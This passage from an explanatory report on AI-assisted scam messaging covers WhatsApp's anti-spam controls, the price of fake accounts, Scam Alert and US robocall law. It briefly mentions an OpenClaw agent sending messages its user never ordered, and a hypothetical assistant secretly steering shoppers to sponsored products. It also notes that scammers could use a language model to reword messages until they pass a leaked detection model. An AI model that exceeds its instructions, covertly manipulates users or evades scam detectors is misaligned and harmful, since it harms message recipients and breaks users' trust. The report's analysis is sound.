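A language model weakens some of these signals more than others. It can write at a human pace, and its operator can make the typing notice appear. The operator still needs a phone number and a network connection, and still has to avoid annoying people. Long scams draw few early complaints, because a target who enjoys the conversation has no reason to complain before losing money.

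### Why removal counts say little

WhatsApp banned over 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025). Meta said it caught accounts before the scam centres could use them. Chris Hauk, a privacy advocate at Pixel Privacy, told Information Security Buzz that nobody can know whether this put "even a small dent" in the total.

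Hauk is right, because the number of removals depends both on how many bad accounts exist and on what share of them the company catches. Suppose scammers open 10 million accounts and WhatsApp bans 6.8 million, leaving 3.2 million. If they open 30 million the next year and WhatsApp bans 15 million, removals have more than doubled, but nearly five times as many scam accounts remain.

Meta's *Scam Protection Center* reports that the company removed 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and detected 99.9% of them before anyone reported them. This percentage can mislead because it covers only the accounts Meta removed and excludes fake accounts that Meta never found.

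An even larger figure comes from Singapore, where police announced in September 2026 that information-sharing had led Meta to act against nearly 3.8 million scam-linked entities, pages and accounts that year. About 96% of these (3.64 million) came from a single sweep in July, which *3.6m 'shell pages' on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams* (Sun, 2026) describes as a removal of dormant "shell pages". These are mostly empty, inactive pages that scammers can buy for later use, according to *Singapour : Meta supprime 3,7 millions de comptes liés à des arnaques* (La Télé, 2026). The headline *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (Digital Journal, 2026), which uses the news agencies' figure of 3.7 million, calls them all scammers' accounts. The shell pages were all on Facebook and Instagram, so the figure is not evidence about WhatsApp.

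Removing empty pages may well prevent fraud, but it would be a mistake to picture 3.7 million scammers losing their accounts.

Prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks the rules, is a better measure. Companies estimate it by checking a random sample of views. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives prevalence for nudity on Instagram, which rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because Meta changed how it trains reviewers. For scams, the report gives only the number of removals, such as 159 million advertisements in 2025.

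WhatsApp can't sample encrypted messages, but it could ask a random sample of users how often strangers try to defraud them. When the Mozilla Foundation asked WhatsApp which of its election measures had worked best and how it measured that, the company replied that looking at its features in isolation doesn't show their full effect. That may be true, but companies routinely test combinations of features by giving them to some users and not others.

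Police statistics come closer to measuring harm. In Singapore, cases on WhatsApp and Telegram fell markedly in 2025 while those on TikTok rose. The messaging apps' controls may have worked, or scammers may have moved elsewhere, and the totals don't show which. Meta says that scammers move each target between services so that no single service sees the whole scheme. In a Cambodian operation that Meta and OpenAI disrupted, scammers used ChatGPT to write a text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat. They soon sent targets on to Telegram, told them to like TikTok videos, and then asked for a cryptocurrency deposit.

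### What a fake account costs

If bans and registration checks work, fake accounts should be expensive. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested this in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025). Their index tracks daily what sellers charge to receive a platform's registration code on a throwaway number, for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

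The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* found that WhatsApp and Telegram were consistently expensive, averaging $1.02 and $0.89 per verification. Instagram and X cost $0.10. Average prices also varied by country, from $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia to $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the UK. It attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID requirements.

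The higher price of fake WhatsApp accounts is only weak evidence that WhatsApp has better defences. People can see the phone number behind a WhatsApp or Telegram account, so anyone who wants to pass as local needs a local number, and that demand raises the price. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verifications rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but there was no such link with elections on Facebook or Instagram. The researchers suspect that political influence operations were buying accounts. WhatsApp has since introduced usernames, which may let people chat without showing their number and could make foreign numbers more useful.

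The Cambridge team also tried to buy verifications for US Facebook accounts. They succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms block the cheap virtual numbers that companies buy in bulk, while a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. At a 21% success rate, a buyer needs nearly five attempts per account on average, so blocking virtual numbers hinders scammers, but they can avoid the block by paying for numbers on physical SIM cards.

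Roozenbeek told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial". The figures support this for large scams. Replacing all 6.8 million banned WhatsApp accounts at $1.02 each would cost about $7 million, while Americans alone reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. A ban does a scammer more harm than the price of a new account if it interrupts a promising conversation, but not if it comes before the account has written to anyone.

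Faster bans can drive out ordinary spam while the most damaging scams remain profitable. The cost of messaging one stranger is roughly the price of an account divided by the number of people it can message before a ban. If WhatsApp bans a $1.02 account after 50 messages, each message costs about two cents. If it bans the account after five, each costs about 20 cents. A pill advertiser who earns a cent per message would lose money at either price. But the average loss in an American cryptocurrency investment complaint, about $117,000, would pay for more than 500,000 opening messages even at 20 cents each.

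### Limits on writing to strangers

In October 2025, news sites reported that WhatsApp would test a monthly cap on messages to people who don't reply. The cap covers both businesses and ordinary users. Each unanswered message counts toward it, so three follow-ups to the same person use up three, according to Gulf News' *New WhatsApp limits could block messages to people who don’t reply*. WhatsApp did not say how many messages it would allow, according to heise online's *WhatsApp fights spam*, and it does not seem to have published any test results.

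Capping unanswered messages is sensible, because bulk senders get few replies and friends usually reply. But a spammer can open another account when the allowance runs out, as a reader commenting on MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025) pointed out. If the cap were 100 messages a month, sending a million messages would take 10,000 accounts and cost about $10,000, at the average price of about $1 per account. The cap also no longer limits the sender once someone replies, which is when an AI would take over the conversation.

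WhatsApp also restricts accounts that have begun to behave like spammers. It temporarily stops them from starting new chats but lets them reply in existing ones, as PhoneArena's *WhatsApp working on automated restrictions that could reduce spam* described while the feature was in development. Because this is milder than a ban, WhatsApp can use it when it is less certain that an account is sending spam.

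Other apps put more of the burden on the person who receives the message:

| App | When a stranger writes first | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | The chat appears with buttons to block or report the sender | The recipient has to recognise the abuse |
| Signal | The message waits as a request, and the sender can't tell whether the recipient has read it until they accept | Nothing protects someone who accepts |
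| Telegram | The app shows details such as the country of the sender's number; paying subscribers can shut strangers out or charge them to write | The strongest options cost money |
| Apple Messages | With an optional filter on, the message goes to a separate list without an alert, and its links don't work | A reply makes the links work |

These filters mainly reduce interruptions. A scammer who pretends to have the wrong number needs only one polite reply to get past any of them. Filters can also hide a genuine message, such as one from a clinic with a new number. No published trial seems to compare how much money people lose with and without such a filter.

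### Limits on businesses

WhatsApp has much more control over companies that use its business interface, because it knows who they are. Under Meta's *Messaging Limits*, a new business can message 250 different people in any 24 hours outside the customer service window. Verifying its identity can raise this limit to 2,000. The limit then rises automatically to 10,000, then to 100,000, and is finally removed, as long as the business sends high-quality messages and used at least half of its allowance in the past week. Each increase takes effect within six hours, so in principle a well-rated business could go from a limit of 2,000 people to no limit within days.

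According to LiveChat Integrations' *Quality rating & messaging limitations*, the quality rating reflects recipients' blocks, reports and reasons for blocking over the past seven days, with more weight on recent messages. WhatsApp also pauses or disables individual templates that people dislike (WhatsApp, 2026). A business with a medium rating or better can qualify to send up to 1,000 messages a second, which is 150 times the rate that gets a new personal account banned automatically.

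WhatsApp also caps the number of marketing templates each person receives from all businesses combined, according to Meta's *Per-user marketing template message limits*. The cap tightens when someone has stopped reading marketing messages or has a full inbox. The cap doesn't apply in the European Economic Area, the UK, Japan or South Korea. In the United States, WhatsApp doesn't deliver marketing templates.

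Businesses that break WhatsApp's rules get a warning, then blocks on sending for one to 30 days, and eventually a permanent ban. For scams and other severe harms, Meta instead removes the account immediately, according to its *WhatsApp Business Platform policy and spam enforcement*.

The controls on business accounts are probably the strongest on the platform, since a company that loses its account also loses its registered name and its customers' replies. But the quality rating measures annoyance, and a persuasive assistant may not annoy anyone. The curiosity hook that De Freitas and colleagues tested, for example, kept people talking without putting them off the app. A shopping assistant that secretly favoured sponsored products could earn an excellent rating. The daily limits don't apply inside the customer service window, so they have no effect on a conversation already under way.

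### Scam Alert

WhatsApp's newest control does read messages, but on the user's own phone. Meta (2026) described the design of Scam Alert in August, when a small group of users began testing it. WhatsApp released it to everyone on 8 December 2026, according to Starks (2026), in *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*. It works as follows:

1. The user turns it on in the settings, and the phone downloads a small AI model that Meta trained on scam conversations that users had reported.
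2. The model checks incoming messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. It looks at wording and at how the conversation develops.
3. If a chat looks like a scam, WhatsApp pauses it before the user can type. It shows why, where the sender is messaging from and which groups the two have in common. The sender can't see the warning.
4. The user blocks and reports the sender, or marks the chat as trusted, in which case Scam Alert never flags it again.

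No messages go to WhatsApp automatically. Someone who marks a chat as trusted can choose to send the last five messages to help improve the model. Otherwise Meta receives only totals, such as how many warnings appeared and how many people blocked the sender. The system adds random noise to these totals so that they reveal nothing about any one person.

Software that searches private messages for scams could also search them for political opinions, so Meta has tried to make it hard to change its scam-detection model secretly. It records a fingerprint of every version in a public log that nobody can edit, and the phone rejects any version that isn't in the log. Users can see which messages the model flagged, and outside researchers can test the model.

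That openness could help scammers, since one who got hold of the scam-detection model could use a language model to reword a message cheaply until it passes. Meta has invited researchers to report ways of evading the detection model, but it has published no figures on how many scams the model catches or how often it is wrong.

False alarms matter because most strangers are harmless. Suppose one in 100 new chats from unknown numbers is a scam, and the model catches 80% of scams and wrongly flags 2% of other chats. In 10,000 chats it would flag 80 scams and 198 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of the warnings would be wrong. Users would soon learn to ignore them. Meta could avoid this by flagging only the most obvious cases, but it would then miss more scams.

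Notebookcheck criticised Scam Alert's limit to non-contacts because, it argued, the most dangerous scams come from people already in a user's address book. A scammer can reach a user as a contact by taking over a friend's account or by asking the user to save a new number. Scam Alert is therefore most useful in the first few days of a long scam, when the conversation looks least suspicious. The three commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of the study's romance-baiting chats. Scam Alert might do better, since Meta trained it on real scams, but nobody has published a comparison.

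Even so, this is the first WhatsApp control that responds to what a stranger writes without waiting for a report. If Meta published the rate of warnings alongside tests of the model's accuracy, outsiders could also estimate how common scam approaches are among people who use the control, a measure that is currently missing.

### Meta's financial interest

Meta decides how strictly to enforce these rules, and it also earns money from advertisers who break them. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, roughly $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta replied that the estimate was rough and included too much, and that the documents gave a selective picture of its work against fraud.

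US lawmakers called for an investigation into Meta's alleged "facilitation of and profiting from" fraudulent advertising (The Record, *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*). In March 2026, Meta announced new scam defences and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, up from the 134 million it had reported in early December (PPC Land, 2026). The rising total can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how many scam advertisements ran or how much Meta earned from them.

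The conflict matters in messaging apps because many scams, such as Singapore's investment groups, start with an advertisement, and the controls on messages to strangers do little to protect people who respond to the ad.

Meta has less reason to tolerate scammers who use ordinary WhatsApp accounts than those who buy advertising, because ordinary accounts don't pay to send messages. It has also given up income by refusing to deliver marketing templates to American numbers, although it charges businesses for them elsewhere. This may be good for its business in the long term, since people leave apps that fill up with spam. The case for independent checks is therefore strongest for advertising, but outsiders can't verify the figures for account bans either.

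### Which controls reach an AI agent

The controls that apply to an agent depend on how it enters the chat:

| Route | Controls that apply | What gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| Platform assistant | Meta's own product rules, and the user's choice to stop using it | Anything Meta decides to allow |
| Third-party assistant | Templates, daily limits, quality rating, penalties for businesses | Manipulation that users don't notice or don't mind |
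| Delegated agent | Sending-rate checks, caps on unanswered messages, blocks on new chats | A wrong or harmful message to an existing contact |
| Undisclosed agent | The same checks, registration checks, and Scam Alert if the recipient has turned it on | Slow conversations, and chats with people who have saved the number |

WhatsApp can also remove a third-party assistant altogether, as its rules on general-purpose assistants already do in most countries.

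Many delegated agents reach WhatsApp by linking to the user's account as a laptop would, and WhatsApp's block on new chats covers linked devices. Whapi.Cloud's *Account on linked devices is restricted and the message status is "failed"*, a help page from a company that sells automated access to WhatsApp, shows the notice that blocked customers see, with a countdown that can run for days. An agent that suddenly wrote to hundreds of strangers would probably trigger the block.

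WhatsApp's rules prohibit automated messaging from ordinary accounts, whatever its purpose. A helpful agent that answers its user's messages looks much like a scammer's bot to WhatsApp, because both send messages without anyone typing. If WhatsApp tightens its detection to catch undisclosed agents, it will also catch people who let an assistant answer their messages, and they could lose the account they use to reach their families.

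## What did anti-robocall law achieve, and does it cover chat agents?

American anti-robocall law lets people make companies pay for unwanted calls, but it has not clearly reduced the number of calls. People in the United States received roughly 53 billion robocalls in 2024, slightly more than in 2021. The law covers AI agents that speak on the phone. It covers agents that write text messages only in narrow circumstances, and it probably doesn't cover WhatsApp messages.

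### What the law requires

A robocall is a phone call that is dialed automatically or uses a recorded or artificial voice. Congress restricted robocalls in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, writes the detailed rules, and people who receive illegal calls can sue the caller.

The Act requires callers to get a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, or with an autodialer, a machine that generates and dials numbers. Emergency calls and some alerts, such as a bank's fraud warning, are exempt. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) explains that the agency also treats a text as a robocall if an autodialer sent it.

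A separate rule covers sales calls and messages, whatever equipment the seller uses. Sellers may not solicit people who have put their number on the National Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003. The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, defines a solicitation as a call or message that encourages someone to buy, rent or invest in something. The definition excludes calls and messages from nonprofits, from businesses that already have a relationship with the person, and from callers who have permission.

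Someone who receives an illegal robocall can claim $500 per call, and a court can triple that to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly, according to Cooley, a law firm. Damages for Do Not Call violations can reach the same amounts, but a person can sue only after more than one call from the same seller within 12 months. A class action covers everyone affected in one lawsuit, so a company that illegally robocalls 10,000 people could owe $5 million.

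Neither rule seems to have required consent for the Wisconsin campaign in which an AI texted 1.1 million voters. The group had picked undecided voters, so it used a list instead of generating numbers. The texts contained no voice audio, and the group wasn't selling anything.

### How phone companies sign calls

Robocallers often fake the number that appears on the recipient's screen, which makes them hard to block or trace. In 2019 Congress ordered phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for signing calls, and large companies had to start using it by the end of June 2021. It works like this:

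1. The caller's phone company checks what it knows about the customer and the number they are calling from.
2. It attaches a digital signature to the call, which records the two numbers, the time and one of three levels of confidence.
3. The recipient's phone company checks that the signature is genuine. It can then show a "verified" mark, or use the result to help decide whether the call is spam.

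| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A, full attestation | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number |
| B, partial attestation | It knows the customer but not whether they have the right to use the number |
| C, gateway attestation | It knows only where the call entered its network, for example from a foreign company |

The signature covers the number, not the purpose of the call, so a scammer who rents a number under a plausible company name can get an A. The system also requires the signing company to do its checks honestly and every network along the route to pass the signature on, which older equipment cannot do. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found that in 2024 only about two in five calls still had a signature when they arrived.

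STIR/SHAKEN applies to voice calls. There is no equivalent signature on a text message.

### Did the calls stop?

The best-known estimate of robocall volume comes from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app and extrapolates from the calls its users receive. It estimated 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024 (about 155 for every person in the country). These totals include wanted calls such as pharmacy reminders. There is no official count of illegal calls, though Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* puts them in the billions each month.

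Complaints about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which runs the Do Not Call Registry. YouMail's robocall total rose slightly over the same period, so the drop in complaints can't simply reflect fewer calls. Perhaps a larger share of the calls were legitimate, phone companies labelled more of them as spam so that people ignored them, or people gave up complaining. The FCC still receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about anything else.

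Independent evidence is scarce, and the main study predates the signing requirement. *Who's Calling?* (2020), a USENIX Security paper by Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues at North Carolina State University, describes a honeypot of up to 66,606 phone lines set up only to attract unwanted calls. The lines received nearly 1.5 million calls over 11 months. The researchers answered some of them automatically, grouped the recordings into campaigns, and found that most campaigns rarely used the same number twice, which makes blocking individual numbers almost pointless. They also found no evidence that answering an unwanted call leads to more of them. The study is a useful baseline, but nobody seems to have repeated it at that scale to measure the effect of call signing.

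Fines have had little direct effect on the worst offenders, because the government rarely collects them. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. The Federal Trade Commission had collected $121 million of $1.5 billion in judgments since 2004, or 8%. Many of the people behind illegal calls live abroad or have spent the money.

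Cutting off robocallers' phone service seems to work better. In July 2022 the FCC ordered American phone companies to stop carrying calls from a network that had made more than five billion robocalls about car warranties in three months of 2021. The FCC later reported a 99% drop in car warranty calls. But YouMail's robocall total for 2022 was almost the same as for 2021, so calls from others seem to have replaced them.

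The FCC has since relied more on this approach. Phone companies must register in its Robocall Mitigation Database, and any company the FCC removes can no longer send calls into American networks. The FCC (2026) proposed stricter registration requirements in July. In November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, partly to prevent scam calls (Phillips, 2026).

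Meanwhile, fraud moved towards text messages. Federal Trade Commission data show that phone calls were scammers' most common way of reaching people for decades, until texts overtook them in 2022. Reported losses to scams that began with a text rose from $86 million in 2020 to $470 million in 2024. Complaints to the FCC about unwanted texts rose from about 3,300 in 2015 to 18,900 in 2022.

Text complaints were rising years before the call-signing requirement began, so the timing doesn't show that signing pushed scammers into texting. Texting would also attract scammers without call signing because it is cheap, quiet and easy to automate. No study seems to have separated these causes.

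Nobody knows how many robocalls Americans would receive without the Act. Judging by the incentives, it seems to work mainly on identifiable companies with money to lose, because class actions can reach them but can't reach a scam compound in Myanmar.

### What counts as an autodialer

For AI texting, the most important part of the Act is its definition of an autodialer, because the Act's rules on artificial and prerecorded voices don't cover written messages. The U.S. Code defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them.

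In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court read the legal definition of an autodialer narrowly. Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook about logins to an account he said he didn't have. Facebook's system sent the alerts automatically to numbers in its database, and some lower courts had treated any system like that as an autodialer. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that equipment qualifies only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. It pointed out that a broader reading could have made nearly every smartphone an autodialer.

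As a result, a company can text a million numbers from a purchased list without using an autodialer. Most commercial texting uses lists, since sellers prefer to text likely customers rather than random numbers.

### The fake Biden calls and the AI voice ruling

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice and suggested they "save" their votes for the general election. Political consultant Steve Kramer was behind the calls, which appeared to come from the phone of a former state Democratic party official.

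The FCC responded within three weeks. On 8 February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act, as Shankaran, founder of a company that sells AI phone agents, notes in a summary of the rules. An AI voice call to a mobile phone therefore needs the same consent as a recorded message, even if the AI can hold a conversation.

The penalties relied mostly on other rules. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a law against faking caller ID. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Lingo had signed the calls with an A attestation, the highest level, although the caller had no right to use the number. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the state charges, which included voter suppression.

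The Act itself had already been used against a deceptive election call. In 2020, tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas received robocalls falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest or debt collection. The two men responsible, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, were fined about $5.1 million, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The fine was $4,500 for each of 1,141 calls made to mobile phones without consent.

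### Two consumer protections that didn't survive

In the summer of 2024 the FCC proposed requiring robocallers to disclose when they use AI in calls and text messages (The Verge, *The FCC proposes requiring robocallers to disclose when they’re using AI*). Companies would have had to disclose this when asking for consent and again at the start of each AI voice call. This was the FCC's clearest attempt to bring AI-written texts under the Act. Shankaran still described the matter as unsettled in 2026, and the FCC doesn't seem to have adopted the proposal.

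The FCC also adopted a rule that consent to calls should cover only one seller at a time. Without it, someone who asks a comparison website for an insurance quote may tick a box that allows calls from hundreds of its "marketing partners". The rule was due to take effect on 27 January 2025, but a federal appeals court struck it down three days earlier. Ticking one box can therefore still allow AI voice calls from many companies, if the form is clear enough to count as consent.

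### Are texts calls?

The FCC has long treated texts as "calls" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Its 2015 order confirmed this and said that texts sent from the internet to a phone also need consent, according to the summary in the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2015). Courts generally had to accept such readings until June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that the FCC's interpretations don't bind trial courts in private lawsuits (Steptoe, 2026).

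Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether a text counts as a call under the wording of the Act. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that a text is a call because it is an attempt to communicate by telephone (summarised in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). In July, the Seventh Circuit held that a text is not a "telephone call" for people who sue over Do Not Call violations. That decision binds courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

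*Federal Appeals Court Holds Texts Are Not "Telephone Calls"* (Eichhorn and Desilme, 2026) describes two main reasons for the Seventh Circuit's ruling. First, a telephone call in 1991 meant a conversation in sound. Second, other parts of the same section refer to a "telephone call or message", so Congress seems to have deliberately left out messages where it wrote only "telephone call".

McGinley and Scher, two lawyers writing about the case, see a conflict between the appeals courts that makes Supreme Court review more likely. The conflict is only partial, because the Ninth Circuit interpreted the robocall ban and the Seventh Circuit interpreted the right to sue under the Do Not Call rules. A court could follow both rulings. Texts sent from an autodialer without consent would then be illegal everywhere, but people in some states couldn't sue over a marketing text sent from a list.

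The NCLC, a consumer law organisation, warns that if other courts follow the Seventh Circuit, recipients of ordinary marketing texts will have only one of the Act's two grounds for suing, and that ground requires an autodialer. Because of *Duguid*, that would leave them very little basis for suing under the Act. The FCC can still act against senders, and state laws such as Florida's give people separate rights.

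The ruling that AI voices are artificial is also only the FCC's interpretation, so judges could now reject it. That seems unlikely, since a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, both now and in 1991. A court could decide the question in a proposed Texas class action over AI-generated sales calls, reported in Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*.

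### The rules in late 2026

The FCC is trying to cut illegal callers off the network, but it may also loosen its rules for lawful callers. In October 2025, its commissioners voted unanimously to consider simplifying or removing several requirements they thought outdated, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

The rules on withdrawing consent changed on 25 November 2026. Callers previously had to honour any reasonable request to stop. They can now accept requests by only one method if they disclose it clearly, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. One permitted method is replying with a standard word such as "stop", "quit" or "cancel".

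Companies had told the FCC that they often needed staff to process unusual requests by hand. That argument is fair for a simple texting system but weak for an AI agent, because software that can discuss insurance for twenty minutes can also understand "please leave me alone". Under the new rule, the agent's operator could still accept only the word "stop".

The FCC is considering a larger change. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked it to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI voices, to call mobiles without consent. The group's president, David McIntosh, argues that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much protection as a delivery update, which callers can already send without consent. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, told the Associated Press that an exemption would produce a "tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". EPIC,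 a privacy organisation, objects that there is no workable definition of a political call.

McIntosh's free-speech argument has its own problem. In 2020 political consultants asked the Supreme Court to strike down the robocall ban. The Court kept the ban but struck down its exemption for calls about government debt, because the exemption favoured one subject over others. An exemption for politics alone might face the same objection. The FCC could have ruled before the November elections but doesn't seem to have done so.

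If the FCC grants the request, campaigns could have AI agents phone voters with no more permission than they need to text them. No one has published a response rate for AI phone calls to compare with the Wisconsin texts, so it's unclear whether calls would lead to more conversations than texts.

### Two hundred texts about a used car

Suppose a man tells his AI agent to find 200 people nearby who might want to buy his car and message them. The agent uses his accounts, as OpenClaw or ChatGPT's Apple Messages plug-in can. None of the 200 knows him. The table shows how the main rules would probably apply if the agent phoned, texted or messaged them on WhatsApp.

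| Rule | AI voice call | SMS | WhatsApp message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for artificial voices | Applies to every call | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Consent for autodialers | Only if the agent generated the numbers | Only if the agent generated the numbers | Probably doesn't apply |
| Do Not Call | Applies; the person can sue after a second call | Applies under FCC rules; courts disagree on whether the person can sue | Probably doesn't apply |
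| Signed caller ID | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| The service's own limits | Spam labels and blocking | Carriers' spam filters | Automated messaging from personal accounts is banned |

**Phone calls** are the riskiest choice. Without consent, each of the 200 calls to a mobile phone would be illegal as soon as the AI spoke. The man would owe $100,000, or up to $300,000 if a court found that he knew the rules.

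**With SMS**, the outcome depends on where the numbers came from. If the agent collected them from "car wanted" advertisements, it used no number generator and the autodialer rule doesn't apply. If it counted upwards from a local number, that is very close to what Congress had in mind in 1991, and the man could owe the same $100,000. An agent that can write code could build a number generator, but given the Supreme Court's concern about smartphones, a court would probably judge the agent by what it did rather than by what it could do.

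The Do Not Call rule is more likely to cause the man trouble, because the Act has no exception for private sellers. A text encouraging a stranger to buy a car fits the definition of a solicitation, even if the sender sells only one. One text to each person gives none of them grounds to sue, but if the agent sends everyone "Still interested?" the next day, those on the registry may be able to claim up to $500 for each text. If 100 registered people each received two texts, the total could again reach $100,000. Recipients in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin could not bring that claim. In practice, few people would sue a private seller over two texts, and few lawyers would take the case.

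An agent could avoid most of this by checking the registry first, sending one message and staying within the permitted hours of 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. in the recipient's time zone. None of these steps is technically hard, but a person selling a car probably wouldn't know to ask for them, so it matters whether the agent's maker builds them in.

### Does a WhatsApp message count?

No court seems to have decided whether a WhatsApp message is a call under the Act. Arguably it is, because a WhatsApp account is tied to a phone number, and the Ninth Circuit's description of a call as an attempt to communicate by telephone could cover a message typed on one phone and read on another.

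The arguments against coverage are stronger. In 2018 Congress added a definition of "text message" to the part of the Act about faked caller ID, and it excludes messages between users of the same internet messaging service. The definition governs only that part, but it shows that Congress knew how to distinguish WhatsApp messages from SMS. A judge who thinks that even an SMS is not a telephone call is unlikely to think that a WhatsApp message is one. *THE TCPA TEXTS SPLIT GROWS!* (National Law Review, 2026), an article on an Ohio case, treats as absurd the idea that every app message could be a telephone call.

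The closest precedent is a Wisconsin case described in Manatt's *Calls to VoIP App May Trigger TCPA Liability*. A man received more than 60 debt-collection calls in 12 days through TextMe, an internet calling app. The court held that such calls can fall under the Act if the recipient pays for them or loses credit from their account. WhatsApp doesn't charge people to receive messages, so this reasoning wouldn't help its users.

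Because of this distinction, an agent using Apple Messages on an iPhone could send the same words to two neighbours and break the Do Not Call rule with only one of them. Strangers with iPhones will usually get an iMessage, which travels over the internet, while many people with other phones will get an SMS.

Voice notes may also fall outside the Act. In the Ninth Circuit case, the Republican National Committee texted a video with a recorded voice, and the court held that this was not a call using a prerecorded voice because the recipient had to press play. By the same logic, an AI agent could send a recording in a cloned voice over SMS or WhatsApp without the consent it would need to use that voice in a phone call.

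The limits that matter for a used-car ad sent around WhatsApp are therefore WhatsApp's own. Messaging 200 strangers from a personal account could get the sender banned or blocked from starting new chats, but the recipients would receive no money.

### Who is liable, the user or the company?

The Act makes whoever "makes" or "initiates" a call responsible for it. In 2015 the FCC considered what this means for apps that send texts on people's behalf, and looked at who took the steps to send the message and how far anyone else was involved. Two of the apps it examined sent invitations to their users' friends:

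- In TextMe, the user tapped a button to invite friends, chose which ones, and tapped again to send. Arnold & Porter (2015) report that the FCC treated the user as the sender.
- Glide sent invitations automatically to everyone in the user's contacts. The user had little or no control, so the FCC treated the app's developer as the sender, according to Inside Privacy.

The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling and Order* (2015) in effect considered who decided whether to send the messages, to whom, and what they would say. The car seller decided to send messages, but his agent chose the recipients and the wording, so his case falls between TextMe and Glide. If he approved each message, as ChatGPT's plug-in requires by default, he resembles a TextMe user. If he let the agent send everything without his approval, he would probably still be liable because he told it to send the messages.

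General legal principles about people who act for others support the same conclusion. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, suggests that a court might ask whether the human behind an AI system expressly authorised what it did. Here he did, at least in outline. It would be harder to blame him if he had asked the agent only to "help sell the car" and it had texted strangers without being told to.

The company behind an agent faces more legal risk if it runs the sending itself. Because Muse runs in Meta's cloud, Meta is more involved in each message than OpenClaw's developers are. A platform can also be liable if it knowingly lets customers break the law, according to K&L Gates' account of the 2015 order. After *McLaughlin*, though, a court could adopt a different test.

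In *Lowry v. OpenAI*, a Virginia man is trying to hold the maker of an AI model liable for marketing texts that Fresh Start Group sent through numbers from Twilio, a texting service. He seeks to represent everyone on the Do Not Call list who received, without consenting, marketing messages generated on OpenAI's platform. TCPAWorld (2025), a legal blog, calculated that damages could in theory exceed a trillion dollars. The claim will be hard to win, because a company that supplies only the wording seems further from "making" a call than Glide was. If it succeeded, AI companies would have a strong reason to check what their models write to strangers.

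When an agent sends messages that nobody ordered, as Chris Boyd's OpenClaw did, the Act may not make anyone liable. The FCC's 2015 order says that being in someone's phone contacts is not consent to robocalls from an app that person installs. That may not help here, because the software took the numbers from Boyd's contacts instead of generating them, and the messages had no voice and weren't selling anything.

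## Do sender registration, duties to prevent scams and AI disclosure rules work?

Sender registration reduces scams on the channel it covers. Scam texts became much rarer in Singapore after the government made organisations register the names they text under, but scammers could still reach people through apps outside the registry. Britain requires banks to repay scam victims, who get back most of the money the rule covers, but there is no clear sign that the rule prevents fraud. In the main experiment on AI labels, telling readers that AI wrote a message did not make it less persuasive. Nearly all the official evidence compares figures from before and after a rule, which rarely proves that the rule caused the change.

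### Singapore's register of names

An organisation can send an SMS under a name, such as a bank's, instead of a phone number. If networks don't check the name, a scammer can use it too, and the recipient's phone may file the fake message in the same thread as the bank's real ones. Singapore opened its SMS Sender ID Registry in March 2022 to stop this and made it compulsory on 31 January 2023. It works like this:

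1. Any organisation that wants to text people in Singapore under a name registers that name. Foreign companies must register too, and bulk texts have to go through licensed intermediaries, according to Commsrisk, a site about fraud in telecoms.
2. The phone networks check the name on each incoming text against the registry.
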